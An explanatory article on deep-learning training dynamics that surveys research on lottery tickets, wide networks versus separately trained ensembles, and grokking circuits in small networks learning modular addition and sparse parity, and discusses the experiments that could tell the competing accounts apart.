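The growth equation relies on the two assumptions that Martinelli and colleagues question, tiny initial weights and fixed sets of active examples. It also requires very small steps, outgoing weights that have already aligned, and angles that change slowly compared with the lengths. Experiments on CIFAR-10 show how much of the race remains as conditions become more ordinary. Networks with 250 hidden neurons were trained to separate greyscale pictures of aeroplanes and cats from those of cars and birds.

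| Training images | Initial weights | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Very small | Clear exponential growth. After merging near-duplicates, 150 neurons were left and the loss rose by only 0.1%. |
| 200 | Ordinary size | Less distinct exponential growth. Merging neurons changed the loss. |
| 2,000 | Ordinary size | Exponential growth weaker still. Merging neurons changed the loss. |

In all three settings, a neuron's early alignment still helped predict its final size. But a large neuron isn't necessarily a winning ticket in Frankle and Carbin's sense, which requires it to succeed when trained alone or with the other winners. The race explains how some neurons come to dominate, but it's less clear how much it explains about ordinary training, where the differences between winners and losers were smaller.

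A neuron that lags early in training can still matter later. In Pinson's XOR-like task, the clusters were at four different distances from the centre. Four groups of neurons aligned at different speeds, and each group caused its own drop in the loss. Pruning small neurons too early would delete the slower groups. On complicated data, the target directions can also shift after the loss drops, so some neurons that had been losing may still align with a target. More complicated tasks divide the same neurons among more target directions, so fewer neurons compete for each direction and the winners stand out less.

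The order of training examples also affects how close to a solution a neuron has to start. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* gave three neurons the correct directions for three of the four XOR clusters and varied the starting angle of a fourth neuron. The fourth neuron found the remaining cluster from a wider range of angles when training began with easier examples than when the same examples came in random order. At low noise, however, starting with easy examples slightly reduced the number of clusters covered, because it committed neurons to the nearest bad solution. The order stopped mattering in sufficiently wide networks, as we would expect if a wide layer already has neurons that start near every cluster. So in this task, width does seem to work by supplying better starting points.

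### Beyond single neurons and shallow tasks

The lottery in these studies has far fewer tickets than the popular version because each ticket is a single neuron rather than a group of neurons. In the row of the parity table where one neuron in 100 is lucky, 300 neurons have about a 95% chance of including at least one lucky neuron. The roughly 330 million groups of four among those neurons don't affect this chance. Even with fewer tickets, the chance of failure falls exponentially with width, as in the scaling law for independent neurons.

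Parity is also unusually favourable to separate searches. The loss stays flat until the network has nearly found the relevant bits, so the residual barely changes while the neurons are searching. Most practical tasks contain some easy patterns that a network learns within the first few steps, and after that each neuron trains on the residual left by the others. Successful parallel search on parity therefore shows what neurons can do when they hardly interact, but gives little evidence of how often that happens.

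Depth is another obstacle. In a parity task with one hidden layer, a lucky neuron needs only the right input bits, which are available from the first step. A neuron in a later layer of a deep network depends on features that earlier layers haven't learnt yet, so its initial connections can't be lucky in the same simple way. Neither the parity theorems nor Pinson's equations cover this case.

Edelman and colleagues looked for similar benefits in 16 real tabular datasets from fields such as finance, health care and physics. Wider networks nearly always did better, and starting each neuron with only a few connections sometimes also helped, especially when training data were scarce. Networks with two or three hidden layers almost always beat those with one. Compared with random forests, a standard method that combines many decision trees, the best networks had a lower error on seven of the full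 datasets, a higher error on eight and the same error on one. With only 1% of the data, the forests had the lower error on 14 of the 16, though several of the differences were small. Edelman and colleagues suggest that the neurons search in parallel here too. Their evidence is that width helped, but width would also have helped if the extra neurons had made bad minima easier to escape.

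## One wide network compared with many networks trained separately

Researchers can test whether extra neurons act as extra attempts at a task by training several networks separately and averaging their outputs. If a wide network already searches like an ensemble, this should add little.

### The same networks trained apart or as one

Ten networks that differ only in their random initial weights can be combined in two ways. Each can be trained alone and the outputs averaged, or the outputs can be added together and the sum trained as one wide network with no connections between its ten parts. Both methods start with the same neurons and weights. But training the networks alone adjusts each one to reduce its own residual, while training the sum adjusts all ten parts to reduce one shared residual.

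Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, tried both options with ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes. They also tried them with kernel models, which stay in the lazy regime by construction because training adjusts only the linear approximation around the initial weights. These are some of the CIFAR-100 results, as percentages of test images classified correctly:

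| Model | One network | Ten trained apart, then averaged | Sum trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.7 | 76.9 | 68.9 |
| ResNet-28-2 (28 layers, double width) | 76.4 | 81.1 | 73.2 |
| ResNet-28-10 (28 layers, ten times the width) | 81.5 | 84.7 | 81.8 (four networks) |
| Kernel model of a small ResNet | 31.9 (best of ten) | 38.3 | 41.5 |

Averaging separately trained networks added three to five points for all six kinds of ResNet. Joint training made the three narrowest kinds worse than a single network and improved the three widest by at most half a point. Memory limits restricted the widest sums to between four and six networks, so those comparisons slightly favour the ensembles. In the kernel models, however, joint training did better than averaging.

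Averaging ten ResNet-28-2 networks raised accuracy by 4.7 points, which is too much to come from a few lucky runs. The accuracy of single networks varied with a standard deviation of only 0.23 points, so the best of ten would typically beat their mean accuracy by about 0.35 points. The networks were about equally accurate, but they must have learnt different things for averaging to help this much.

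*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) also reports that jointly trained ensembles generally do worse than separately trained ones, and attributes this to an effect it calls learner collusion. For example, if two members would both output 5, one can shift to 8 and the other to 2 without changing their average. They then look diverse but have learnt nothing new, and neither is useful without the other. Such a pair resembles the neurons with huge cancelling outputs in the flat channels described earlier.

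### Why a network stops before it has learnt everything

Allen-Zhu and Li explain the gain from averaging by what they call multi-view data, in which any of several features is enough to identify most examples. A car, for instance, may be recognisable from its wheels or its headlights. Suppose 80% of car pictures show both, 10% show only the wheels and 10% show only the headlights. Training then goes through three steps:

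1. The random initial weights give one feature, say the wheels, a head start, and the network learns it first.
2. The network now classifies 90% of the car pictures correctly and by a wide margin. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, such pictures contribute almost nothing to the gradient.
3. The remaining 10% are too few to teach the network about headlights, so it memorises them from accidental details. It reaches 100% accuracy on the training pictures but only about 90% on new ones.

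Another network may learn the headlights instead. If each network is equally likely to learn either feature, the chance that ten networks all learn the same one is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 512, so their average will almost certainly use both. For two-layer convolutional networks on data of this kind, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a single network's test error is at least 49 times that of a modest ensemble.

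This account would also explain why the jointly trained sum did so badly. Once one part has learnt the wheels, the shared residual shrinks on most pictures, and the other parts lose most of the signal they could have used to learn about headlights. Pinson's racing neurons affect one another in the same way.

A single network has room for more features than it learns from the labels. Allen-Zhu and Li trained single networks to reproduce the ensemble's outputs, which might rate a picture as 90% cat and 10% car, instead of the labels. A ResNet-28-2 trained this way reached 79.0% accuracy, more than half of the ensemble's gain, with no extra neurons. The ensemble's outputs still leave a residual when the network has learnt only one feature.

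They also looked for multiple views in real data by giving new networks only part of the output from an intermediate layer of a trained network. With a quarter of the channels, the accuracy of single ResNet-28-2 networks fell from 76.1% to 72.5%, but an ensemble's fell only from 80.3% to 79.6%. This suggests that different channels carry alternative clues. On artificial data drawn from bell-shaped distributions, ensembles brought little or no benefit, so the advantage of separate training depends on both the data and the networks.

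### Features that a single run leaves out

A classifier that recognises every car by its wheels may do well on its original task but poorly on a different one. Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, trained 50-layer ResNets on ImageNet and used the outputs of their last hidden layers as fixed features for new tasks, training only a linear classifier for each task. One new task was to recognise species in iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

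| Networks | Weights (millions) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | iNaturalist accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 75.6 | 37.9 | 73.2 |
| One, twice as wide | 93.9 | 77.6 | 37.3 | 72.7 |
| One, four times as wide | 375 | 78.5 | 38.7 | 74.8 |
| Four, trained jointly | 94 | 75.6 | 41.9 | 74.1 |
| Four, trained apart | 94 | 78.2 | 46.6 | 78.2 |
| Ten, trained apart | 235 | 78.4 | 49.7 | 79.6 |

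The two sets of four networks have the same architecture and the same number of features, so the nearly five-point gap on iNaturalist must come from how the researchers trained them. On ImageNet, separate training made less difference as networks grew, and the widest single network did slightly better than ten joined ones. A wide network evidently learns enough features for its own task but lacks others that separate runs would find.

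Zhang and Bottou argue that nothing in optimisation drives a network to learn a feature if its existing features already supply the same information about the training task. Weight decay may also destroy such redundant features. An 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with weight decay reached 94.9% accuracy on that dataset, but its features gave only 29.2% on CIFAR-100. Without weight decay, the figures were 91.4% and 49.7%. Some features that look absent from an ordinary network may therefore have formed and then faded, although weight decay could also have prevented them from forming.

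Joint training can also fail to use features the network already has. When Zhang and Bottou joined separately trained networks and then trained them as one network on a new task, the combined network performed poorly.

### When training doesn't change the features

The kernel models' opposite result has a clear mathematical explanation. In a random-feature model, the hidden neurons keep their random incoming weights and training adjusts only the outgoing ones. If there are more neurons than training examples, gradient descent from zero reaches the exact fit with the smallest weights. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, show that the prediction of such a model at a new input x has two parts:

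h(x) = h∞(x) + e(x)

Here h∞ is the prediction of a single model with infinitely many neurons, and e is an error that depends on which random neurons the model has. This error averages to zero, so averaging infinitely many finite models gives exactly h∞. A wider model has a smaller error. Dern and colleagues prove that a finite ensemble and a single model with the same total number of neurons usually make nearly the same predictions.

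Here a wide network behaves like an ensemble but, as in the lazy regime generally, only in the averaging sense. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) proves that, for models with a penalty on large weights, one large model always has a lower expected error than several smaller ones with the same total number of features, provided the penalty is set to its best value. This may be because joint training can weigh every feature against all the others, whereas separate models can weigh each feature only against others in the same model.

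Dern and colleagues also tested ordinary ReLU networks on house-price data with 12,000 training examples. As the networks in an ensemble became overparameterised, the ensemble's predictions moved closer to those of one large network, though the change was less sharp than for random features. They cite an earlier finding that the predictions of four ResNet-18s combined correlate strongly with those of one network four times as wide. Correlated predictions are still compatible with the differences of a few points that Allen-Zhu and Li measured.

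### Fresh data and repeated data

Even when networks do learn features, an ensemble doesn't always win. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained networks of many widths on images and text, mostly with fresh examples at every step. They scaled the weights and learning rates so that networks would keep learning features however wide they became. The disadvantage of a narrow network then has two parts:

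loss of one narrow network − loss of an infinitely wide one = variance + bias

Averaging many narrow networks with different initial weights removes the variance. The bias is the difference from a wide network that remains. If a wide network were just an average of narrow ones, there would be no bias. Vyas and colleagues, who used their widest networks to stand in for infinite width, found that in narrow networks the bias was much larger than the variance, so one wide network beat an ensemble of narrower ones. The bias was larger on harder tasks such as ImageNet and language modelling.

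They traced one source of the bias in a lazy network, where each pattern of error shrinks independently at a fixed rate. Narrow networks had nearly the same set of rates as wide ones, but more of the target lay in the patterns that shrink slowly. Averaging narrow networks doesn't correct the bias, because they all share it.

Sufficiently wide networks of different widths also gave nearly the same outputs on individual test images. The width needed was about 128 channels on CIFAR-5m, a set of about five million small images, and about 512 on ImageNet. This is hard to reconcile with a lottery-ticket account in which each training run succeeds through a different subnetwork, but it fits the mean-field picture, in which a wide layer contains enough neurons of every kind.

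It also seems to contradict Allen-Zhu and Li, whose networks learnt different features from different starting points. Repeated data may explain the difference. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their networks on the same images until the networks had memorised them, and in the multi-view account memorising ends the search. A network can't memorise images it will never see again, so cars without visible wheels would keep producing a residual until the network learnt about headlights. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, but Vyas and colleagues found that repeating data with half the labels wrong could make an ensemble of narrow networks better than an ensemble of wide ones.

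Language models show a similar division. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They fitted curves to the losses to estimate the limit of each method. A single model that grew without limit would approach a loss of 3.43, while an ensemble with ever more models of 300 million weights each would approach 3.34. An ensemble of three such models already had a loss below 3.43. Training each member longer and with weaker weight decay lowered the ensemble's estimated limit to 3.27, even though those settings were worse for a single model.

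Kim and colleagues cite the multi-view account as an explanation. They also found that the ensemble kept most of its advantage when its members started from identical weights but saw the data in different orders. The initial weights therefore can't fully determine which features a model learns, just as they didn't determine which weights survived pruning in Grosse and Backes's experiments.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, offer a simpler explanation for part of the gain. Their validation loss reached its lowest point after roughly 9 to 14 passes through the data and then rose. With 100 million tokens, the average of four models had a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width, for the same amount of training computation. In their random-feature theory, the squared error of an ensemble of E models is

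S + (M − S)/E

where M is the average squared error of one model and S is the part that all the models share. When the number of features equals the number of examples, S stays bounded late in training while M keeps growing, so averaging removes most of the damage. An ensemble can therefore win by cancelling the noise that overtraining adds, even if its members have learnt no complementary features.

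Without such heavy reuse of data, a single larger model usually still does better than an ensemble. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared ensembles of two or three models with single models that had either the same total number of weights or the same training computation. Most ensembles had higher loss, but the gap generally narrowed as the models grew. Doubling the size of the members reduces the gain from averaging by only about 5% to 13%, while the loss that remains after averaging falls faster. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues predict that ensembles will eventually do better than single models if these trends continue, though on ordinary text they have seen this in only a few cases.

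They also measured when differences between models arise by training one small language model part of the way, then training copies of it on the remaining data in different orders. According to their fitted curve, copies that share the first eighth of training lose about a third of the gain from averaging fully separate models, and copies that share the first half lose 63%. Much of what a model will learn is evidently fixed partway through training, which fits local search from one point better than a search that keeps many alternatives open.

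### The number of neurons and the number of weights

Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights, because both the inputs and the outputs of each layer double, so one network has about as many weights as four networks of half the width. In *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*, Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov (2020) divided a standard budget of 36.8 million weights among different numbers of image networks. On CIFAR-100, one network reached 80.60% accuracy, while an ensemble of sixteen networks of a quarter of the width reached 82.52%. They found a similar advantage for other image networks and for a translation model, except at the smallest budgets. Dividing the budget too far is harmful because very small networks make errors that averaging can't correct.

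Together, the sixteen networks have as many weights as the single network but four times as many channels. The ensemble is equivalent to a network four times as wide as the single one, with fifteen sixteenths of its connections missing. Its advantage could therefore come from separate training or from the additional channels.

Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020), in *Are Wider Nets Better Given the Same Number of Parameters?*, separated width from the number of weights within a single network. They widened an 18-layer ResNet but deleted random connections before training, so that the number of weights stayed the same. The deleted connections never returned. On ImageNet they found:

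| Channels in first layer | Weights in dense network (millions) | Dense accuracy (%) | Accuracy with 11.7 million weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.7 | 68.0 | 68.0 (nothing deleted) |
| 90 | 22.8 | 69.1 | 69.6 |
| 128 | 45.7 | 70.2 | 70.0 |
| 181 | 90.7 | 70.9 | 70.7 |
| 256 | 180.6 | 71.9 | 70.5 |

At 181 channels, the sparse network achieved about 91% of the dense network's improvement with an eighth as many weights. Even wider sparse networks were less accurate, because with so few connections per neuron they had trouble fitting even the training data.

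A lottery over arbitrary groups of weights doesn't predict a benefit from width when the number of weights is fixed. Each weight can be in or out of a subnetwork, so 11.7 million weights give the same number of possible subnetworks at every width. A lottery over neurons does predict some benefit, as long as each neuron still has enough connections. In the sparse-parity experiments, wide networks needed less data when each neuron started with few connections, which fits this prediction. But changes in the loss landscape could produce the same benefit.

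Golubeva and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer and exactly 3,970 weights on MNIST. A fully connected network of that size has five hidden neurons, but the best ReLU networks had 16 or 32 times as many, with only 3% to 6% of the possible connections. Extra width helped even without a nonlinear function between the layers, so a greater ability to represent complicated functions can't fully explain the benefit. Widening networks brought almost no benefit when the number of weights was kept fixed by narrowing every other layer.

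Some of Chirkova and colleagues' advantage may therefore come from having more channels. The number of channels can't fully explain the advantage of ensembles in general, since Allen-Zhu and Li's jointly trained sums had as many channels as the same networks trained separately and did worse. Training Chirkova and colleagues' sixteen networks as one sum would show how much separate training contributed to their advantage.

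### Networks built to hold several predictors

Engineers can deliberately make one network hold many predictors. Dropout does this loosely by running a random subnetwork at each training step. A layer of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible subnetworks, so a run of a million steps trains only a tiny fraction of them directly. The others can work only because they share weights with the trained ones. If each neuron is switched off half the time, two random subnetworks typically share about half of their active neurons. A step that improves one therefore also changes the other, so the predictors are not independent.

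A method called MIMO (multi-input multi-output), described in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (2020), comes much closer to independence. During training, the network receives several unrelated images at once, such as a dog, a lorry and a frog, and must label each one at a separate output. The lorry doesn't help the network label the dog, so the three outputs gain little by sharing features. After training, the network receives the same new image at all three inputs and averages its three answers to make a prediction. The researchers found that the three subnetworks had settled in distinct regions of low loss and often disagreed, so one network can hold at least three nearly independent solutions.

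The control experiment used a network with three outputs but only one input image. Each output was trained on its own error, so the outputs did not share the residual that weakened the jointly trained sums. They still ended in the same low-loss region and gave essentially equivalent answers. An ordinary classifier also receives one image at a time, so any features that help one part of it are available to the others.

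## Competing circuits in small networks that generalise late

The parts of an ordinary classifier share their features and their residual, so rival solutions inside it are hard to tell apart. Researchers have followed such solutions most closely in small networks that grok. A network groks if it answers all its training examples correctly early in training, while its accuracy on test examples stays low for a long time and then rises sharply. Power and colleagues first reported this on small algorithmic tasks. Since the network already has a solution that fits its training data, the one that generalises must either form alongside it, which would look like parallel search, or develop out of it, which would look like local search.

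### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that sums wrap round to 0 at 113. They gave it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these, but its test accuracy approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs. They then worked out the circuit from the trained weights:

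1. The network places each number a on a circle by computing cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus and the frequency k is the number of times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round the circle.
2. It multiplies these values to get the position of the sum, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)).
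4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. For a prime modulus, that happens only if c equals a + b after wrapping. For example, take p = 5, k = 1 and the sum 3 + 4:

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b − c | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

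The highest score belongs to 2, which is 7 modulo 5.

One frequency is enough in principle, but with p = 113 and k = 1 the right answer scores 1 and the answer next to it scores 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The transformer used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour −1.97. Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the network's output to confirm that it depended on these five. Deleting any one of them raised the loss significantly, while deleting everything else lowered the loss by 70%.

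### Progress before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the circuit, they used two measures to look for it earlier in training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies contribute to the output. Excluded loss is the training loss when those five are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

| Phase | Epochs | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fell together, so the network was fitting the examples without the five frequencies. |
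| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The weights shrank sharply, the memorised solution faded and test loss suddenly dropped. |

The jump therefore came after the circuit had formed. For thousands of epochs, the network contained both a growing general solution and a memorised one that kept it from raising the test score. This fits the simultaneous-improvement reading of parallel search, at least for two candidates. But both measures use the five frequencies that the researchers identified from the finished network, so they can't show whether other frequencies also grew and then shrank.

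### Which frequencies survive

Ding, Guo and colleagues tracked all the frequencies from the start of training in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024). Their networks added numbers modulo 59, which allows 29 frequencies. Each number had an embedding, which is a list of 128 adjustable values. Two hidden layers of 100 neurons turned a pair of embeddings into an answer. A Fourier transform splits the embeddings into the 29 frequencies, and the size of each part is that frequency's signal. All 29 signals were similar at initialisation, but by the end of training all but three to five had usually decayed almost to zero.

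To find out what predicts survival, Ding and colleagues took ten sets of initial embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other initial weights and the choice of training examples. A frequency's survival rate correlated with its initial signal at 0.85. Frequencies whose signals shrank least in the first few steps also survived more often. A simple classifier using both measurements separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. If three to five of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that none will is right 83% to 90% of the time. The classifier's accuracy is therefore less impressive than it sounds, unless the sample contained similar numbers of survivors and non-survivors.

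Their interventions are better evidence. A frequency survived nearly every time when they made its initial signal much larger than the others, and rarely when they made it much smaller. They also built embeddings in which two frequencies had substantial signals and all the others were close to zero. The frequency with the larger signal always survived, and the other survived more often the stronger they made its signal. A larger initial signal therefore makes a frequency more likely to survive, as it should if the selection reading is right.

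The survivors depend on one another, however. A trained network stripped down to one frequency couldn't add. With two its loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero. Ding and colleagues also tried removing frequencies before training:

| Frequencies left in the initial embeddings | Result |
|---|---|
| The eventual strongest | The network revived others and finished with four. |
| The eventual two strongest | The network solved the task with these two, and learnt faster than from the full embeddings. |
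| One or two chosen at random | The network struggled and finished with at least three. |

The random pairs also had no competing frequencies in the initial embeddings, so the two strongest frequencies must have had some other advantage. A frequency completely absent from the initial embeddings could still become part of the solution, which counts against a strict selection account.

Ding and colleagues modelled the competition with equations from ecology. Their first version, like the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey, included products of two signals and overfitted the data. A simpler version worked better:

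rate of change of xᵢ = bᵢ + sum over all frequencies j of αᵢⱼxⱼ

where xᵢ is the signal of frequency i. A negative αᵢⱼ means that frequency i tends to decline when frequency j is strong, and a positive one means that j seems to help i. The fitted equations reproduced the signals closely, even with most of the coefficients set to zero, and they contained both competing and cooperating pairs. But the full version has 870 coefficients, fitted to paths the researchers had already recorded. The fit describes how the signals move together without establishing that one frequency pushes another down. A stronger test would use the coefficients to predict what happens when someone removes a frequency.

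In other networks, frequencies compete within each neuron, but all of them survive in the layer as a whole. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports that each of 512 neurons settled on a single frequency, while the layer kept all 11 frequencies available for p = 23. The winner in each neuron tends to be the frequency that starts with the largest size and the best match between its incoming and outgoing waves. Neurons with the same frequency end up with evenly spread phases, so their errors cancel when the output layer adds them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that one-layer networks without attention learnt all the available frequencies, about half as many as the modulus, while one-layer transformers learnt far fewer.

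### A small subnetwork takes over

Frequencies are patterns spread over many weights, but the lottery explanation is usually about subnetworks. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) looked for competition between groups of neurons on a sparse parity task in which three of 40 bits matter. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples, using weight decay, and repeated the experiment five times. At each point in training, they deleted the neurons with the smallest incoming weights for as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. The remaining neurons are the active subnetwork.

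While the network was memorising, the active subnetwork was large. When test accuracy jumped, it shrank to six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two. A network needs eight neurons if each recognises one of the 2³ patterns of three bits, but Merrill and colleagues found a construction that needs only six. A four-neuron solution also exists, but training never produced it.

They then traced the surviving neurons back through training. Until shortly before the jump, these neurons were on average about as large as the others. The surviving neurons then grew rapidly while the rest decayed, and soon could reproduce the full network's predictions on their own. The neurons that had been most active during memorisation mostly died out. Of these studies, this one most closely matches the picture of a small subnetwork outcompeting a large one.

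Merrill and colleagues identified the winning neurons only at the end, though, and didn't change any neuron's size to test the effect. They call the growth of these neurons a "likely" cause of the takeover. The neurons may also have had unequal chances despite their similar sizes before the jump, since the earlier rewinding experiment on parity found that winning neurons had favourable initial connections.

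In at least one task, the losing subnetwork did more than store memorised answers. A transformer learning modular addition already scored above chance on the test set before its accuracy jumped. Its score matched the share of test pairs it could answer by swapping the two numbers and recalling a training example. The network had apparently learnt that order doesn't matter before it learnt to add. This partial rule lies between memorising and generalising, and it is easier to explain if solutions develop in steps.

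### The cost of each circuit in weights

Why would training abandon a solution that already fits every training example? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the general solution does the same job with smaller weights. Their networks minimise

total loss = prediction loss + α × ½ × (length of the weight vector)²

where α sets the strength of weight decay. Prediction loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, which requires larger weights, and weight decay pushes the other way. A circuit is more efficient if it achieves the same confidence with a shorter weight vector. Varma and colleagues propose that grokking occurs when a memorising circuit forms quickly and a more efficient general one forms slowly. In a simulation with one adjustable strength for each circuit, they found the delay only when the general circuit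 was both slower to learn and more efficient.

The theory predicts a critical dataset size, above which a memorising circuit needs more weight than a general one, because memorising needs extra weight for each new example and the general circuit doesn't. Suppose that memorising requires a squared weight length of 0.01 per example and that the general circuit requires 20 in total. Memorising then requires 10 for 1,000 examples, which is less than the general circuit, but 40 for 4,000 examples, which is more. The two are equal at 2,000 examples, which would be the critical dataset size.

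Varma and colleagues tested the prediction in several ways, mostly with one-layer transformers adding modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on so much data that the general circuit produced nearly all the output. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, but the others did not.

They also took networks that had generalised perfectly and continued training them on a small subset of the data. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell almost to zero, which the researchers call ungrokking. The threshold was sharp and was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts, because changing the strength scales the penalty on both circuits by the same factor. They then trained 200 networks on datasets close to the critical size. At least six settled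 at intermediate test accuracy, including one at 83%, as if neither circuit had fully dominated.

These results strongly support efficiency as an explanation of where training ends up, but they are less informative about how it gets there. Adding data changes which solution has the lowest total loss, and a single point moving downhill would respond in the same way as two competing circuits. Ungrokking shows that a network can return to memorising after its memorised solution has largely faded, but we can't tell from the test scores whether it revived traces of the old solution or built a new one.

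### One solution, gradually reshaped

All this evidence could also mean that the network contains one solution that slowly changes shape, and that the "candidates" come from how researchers divide it up. A Fourier transform can split any embeddings, even random ones, into frequencies, so finding all 29 frequencies at initialisation doesn't show that the network is developing 29 separate solutions.

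A similar problem affects Ding and colleagues' claim that large embeddings contain good circles from the start. They froze random embeddings, trained only the later layers and found much lower test loss once each embedding had at least as many values as the task had numbers (59). A suitable projection of the embeddings then gives a perfect circle. But with that many random values, a projection can give each number any value, so it could just as easily produce a useless shape. As with masks on random networks, most of the information is in the choice of projection.

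*MINAR* (2026), which studies networks trained to carry out algorithms, found a circuit that generalised by epoch 1,000 but was much larger than the final one. Its extra weights were necessary at that stage, not just left over from memorisation. In another example, the smallest circuit didn't appear until around epoch 18,000. This looks like one solution becoming more compact. However, the main network generalised almost as soon as its training loss settled, so this wasn't a typical case of grokking.

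In *Easing Optimization Paths*, Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2025) report results that partly fit both readings. They trained a small transformer to add the first few numbers in a sequence and ignore the rest. Early gradient steps strengthened connections to both relevant and irrelevant numbers. The irrelevant connections then rose and fell from batch to batch, while the relevant ones grew more consistently and came to dominate. A single step can therefore strengthen several circuits at once. For instance, if an input contains two copies of the same information, the gradient will strengthen the routes from both.

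But the final solution also contained an intermediate step. When the task was to add five digits, each 0 or 1, modulo 2, the trained network first counted the ones and then checked whether the count was odd. After Odonnat and colleagues switched this network to addition modulo 4, it extended the same structure to all 16 possible totals. A network of the same size trained only on the modulo-4 task didn't develop this structure. The simpler task seems to have provided a stepping stone, which is what local search would need. The evidence is mainly pictures of a few training runs, so it illustrates the idea more than it tests it.

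### Interventions that could separate the readings

Watching training is unlikely to settle the matter, because the same curves can describe rivals or parts of one changing solution. The readings make different predictions when someone interferes:

| Intervention | If circuits compete | If one solution is reshaped |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the leading candidate early | A runner-up takes its place, and grows faster than it otherwise would. | The network loses progress and has to rebuild much of what it had. |
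| Boost a weak candidate | It can win, and particular rivals lose their places. | It helps only as far as it fits what the rest of the network is doing. |
| Slow down one candidate | A rival can win permanently. | The same solution arrives later. |
| Transplant a half-formed candidate | It continues to grow in a new network. | It stops growing without its original surroundings. |

Ding and colleagues' experiments are the clearest examples of boosting a frequency. Their results support competition, but they measured whether the boosted frequency survived, not which other frequencies it displaced. A network developing a single solution could give the same result, because that solution would also tend to settle into whichever shape had a head start.

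Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, applied a much larger boost. Their networks' main task was to combine two reorderings of five objects. There are 120 reorderings, and the mathematics of the task divides the 120-dimensional space of embeddings into blocks that play the role of frequencies. Before training, they calculated which blocks could support an exact solution. The two smallest suitable subspaces have 16 dimensions each.

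In twenty ordinary runs, the network memorised its training examples by step 390 but took a median of 64,050 steps to generalise. When Jeong and colleagues confined the embeddings to the 16-dimensional subspace, the median fell to 150. Confining them only at initialisation and then leaving them free also worked, with generalisation at 240 to 270 steps. Smaller head starts gave smaller gains, according to the formula

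steps to generalise = t₀ + C × (initial share in the subspace)⁻ᵖ

where t₀, C and p are fitted constants. Random embeddings have about 16/120, or 13%, of their squared size in the subspace. A curve fitted only to networks with a head start predicted 63,158 steps for the ordinary ones, within 1.4% of the actual median.

This is strong evidence that the delay depends on how much of the right structure the network has at the start. It doesn't distinguish between the two readings, because the researchers kept the total size of the embeddings constant. Increasing the share in the right subspace therefore reduced the share everywhere else. The speedup could come from strengthening one candidate, weakening the others or starting closer to the only available solution.

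Jeong and colleagues also removed the right subspace and left only blocks that confuse some of the reorderings. One such block distinguishes only even reorderings from odd ones, which leaves 60 possible answers, so a network limited to that block can't exceed an accuracy of 1/60. Accuracy stopped at the limits they had calculated in advance. But this intervention removed every adequate candidate, so it couldn't show whether a runner-up would have replaced the winner. To test that, researchers would have to wait until one frequency or block was clearly ahead, delete it alone and continue training.

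Changing how fast one circuit is learned gives more direct evidence of competition. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes networks that memorised their training tasks when there were fewer than about 94 and developed a general circuit when there were more. Few networks ended up in between. Slowing the learning of the general circuit alone shifted this threshold, even though the architecture stayed the same. Near a threshold, a circuit's learning speed can therefore affect which solution the network reaches, not just how soon it gets there. This is hard to explain if the two circuits are only stages of one solution.

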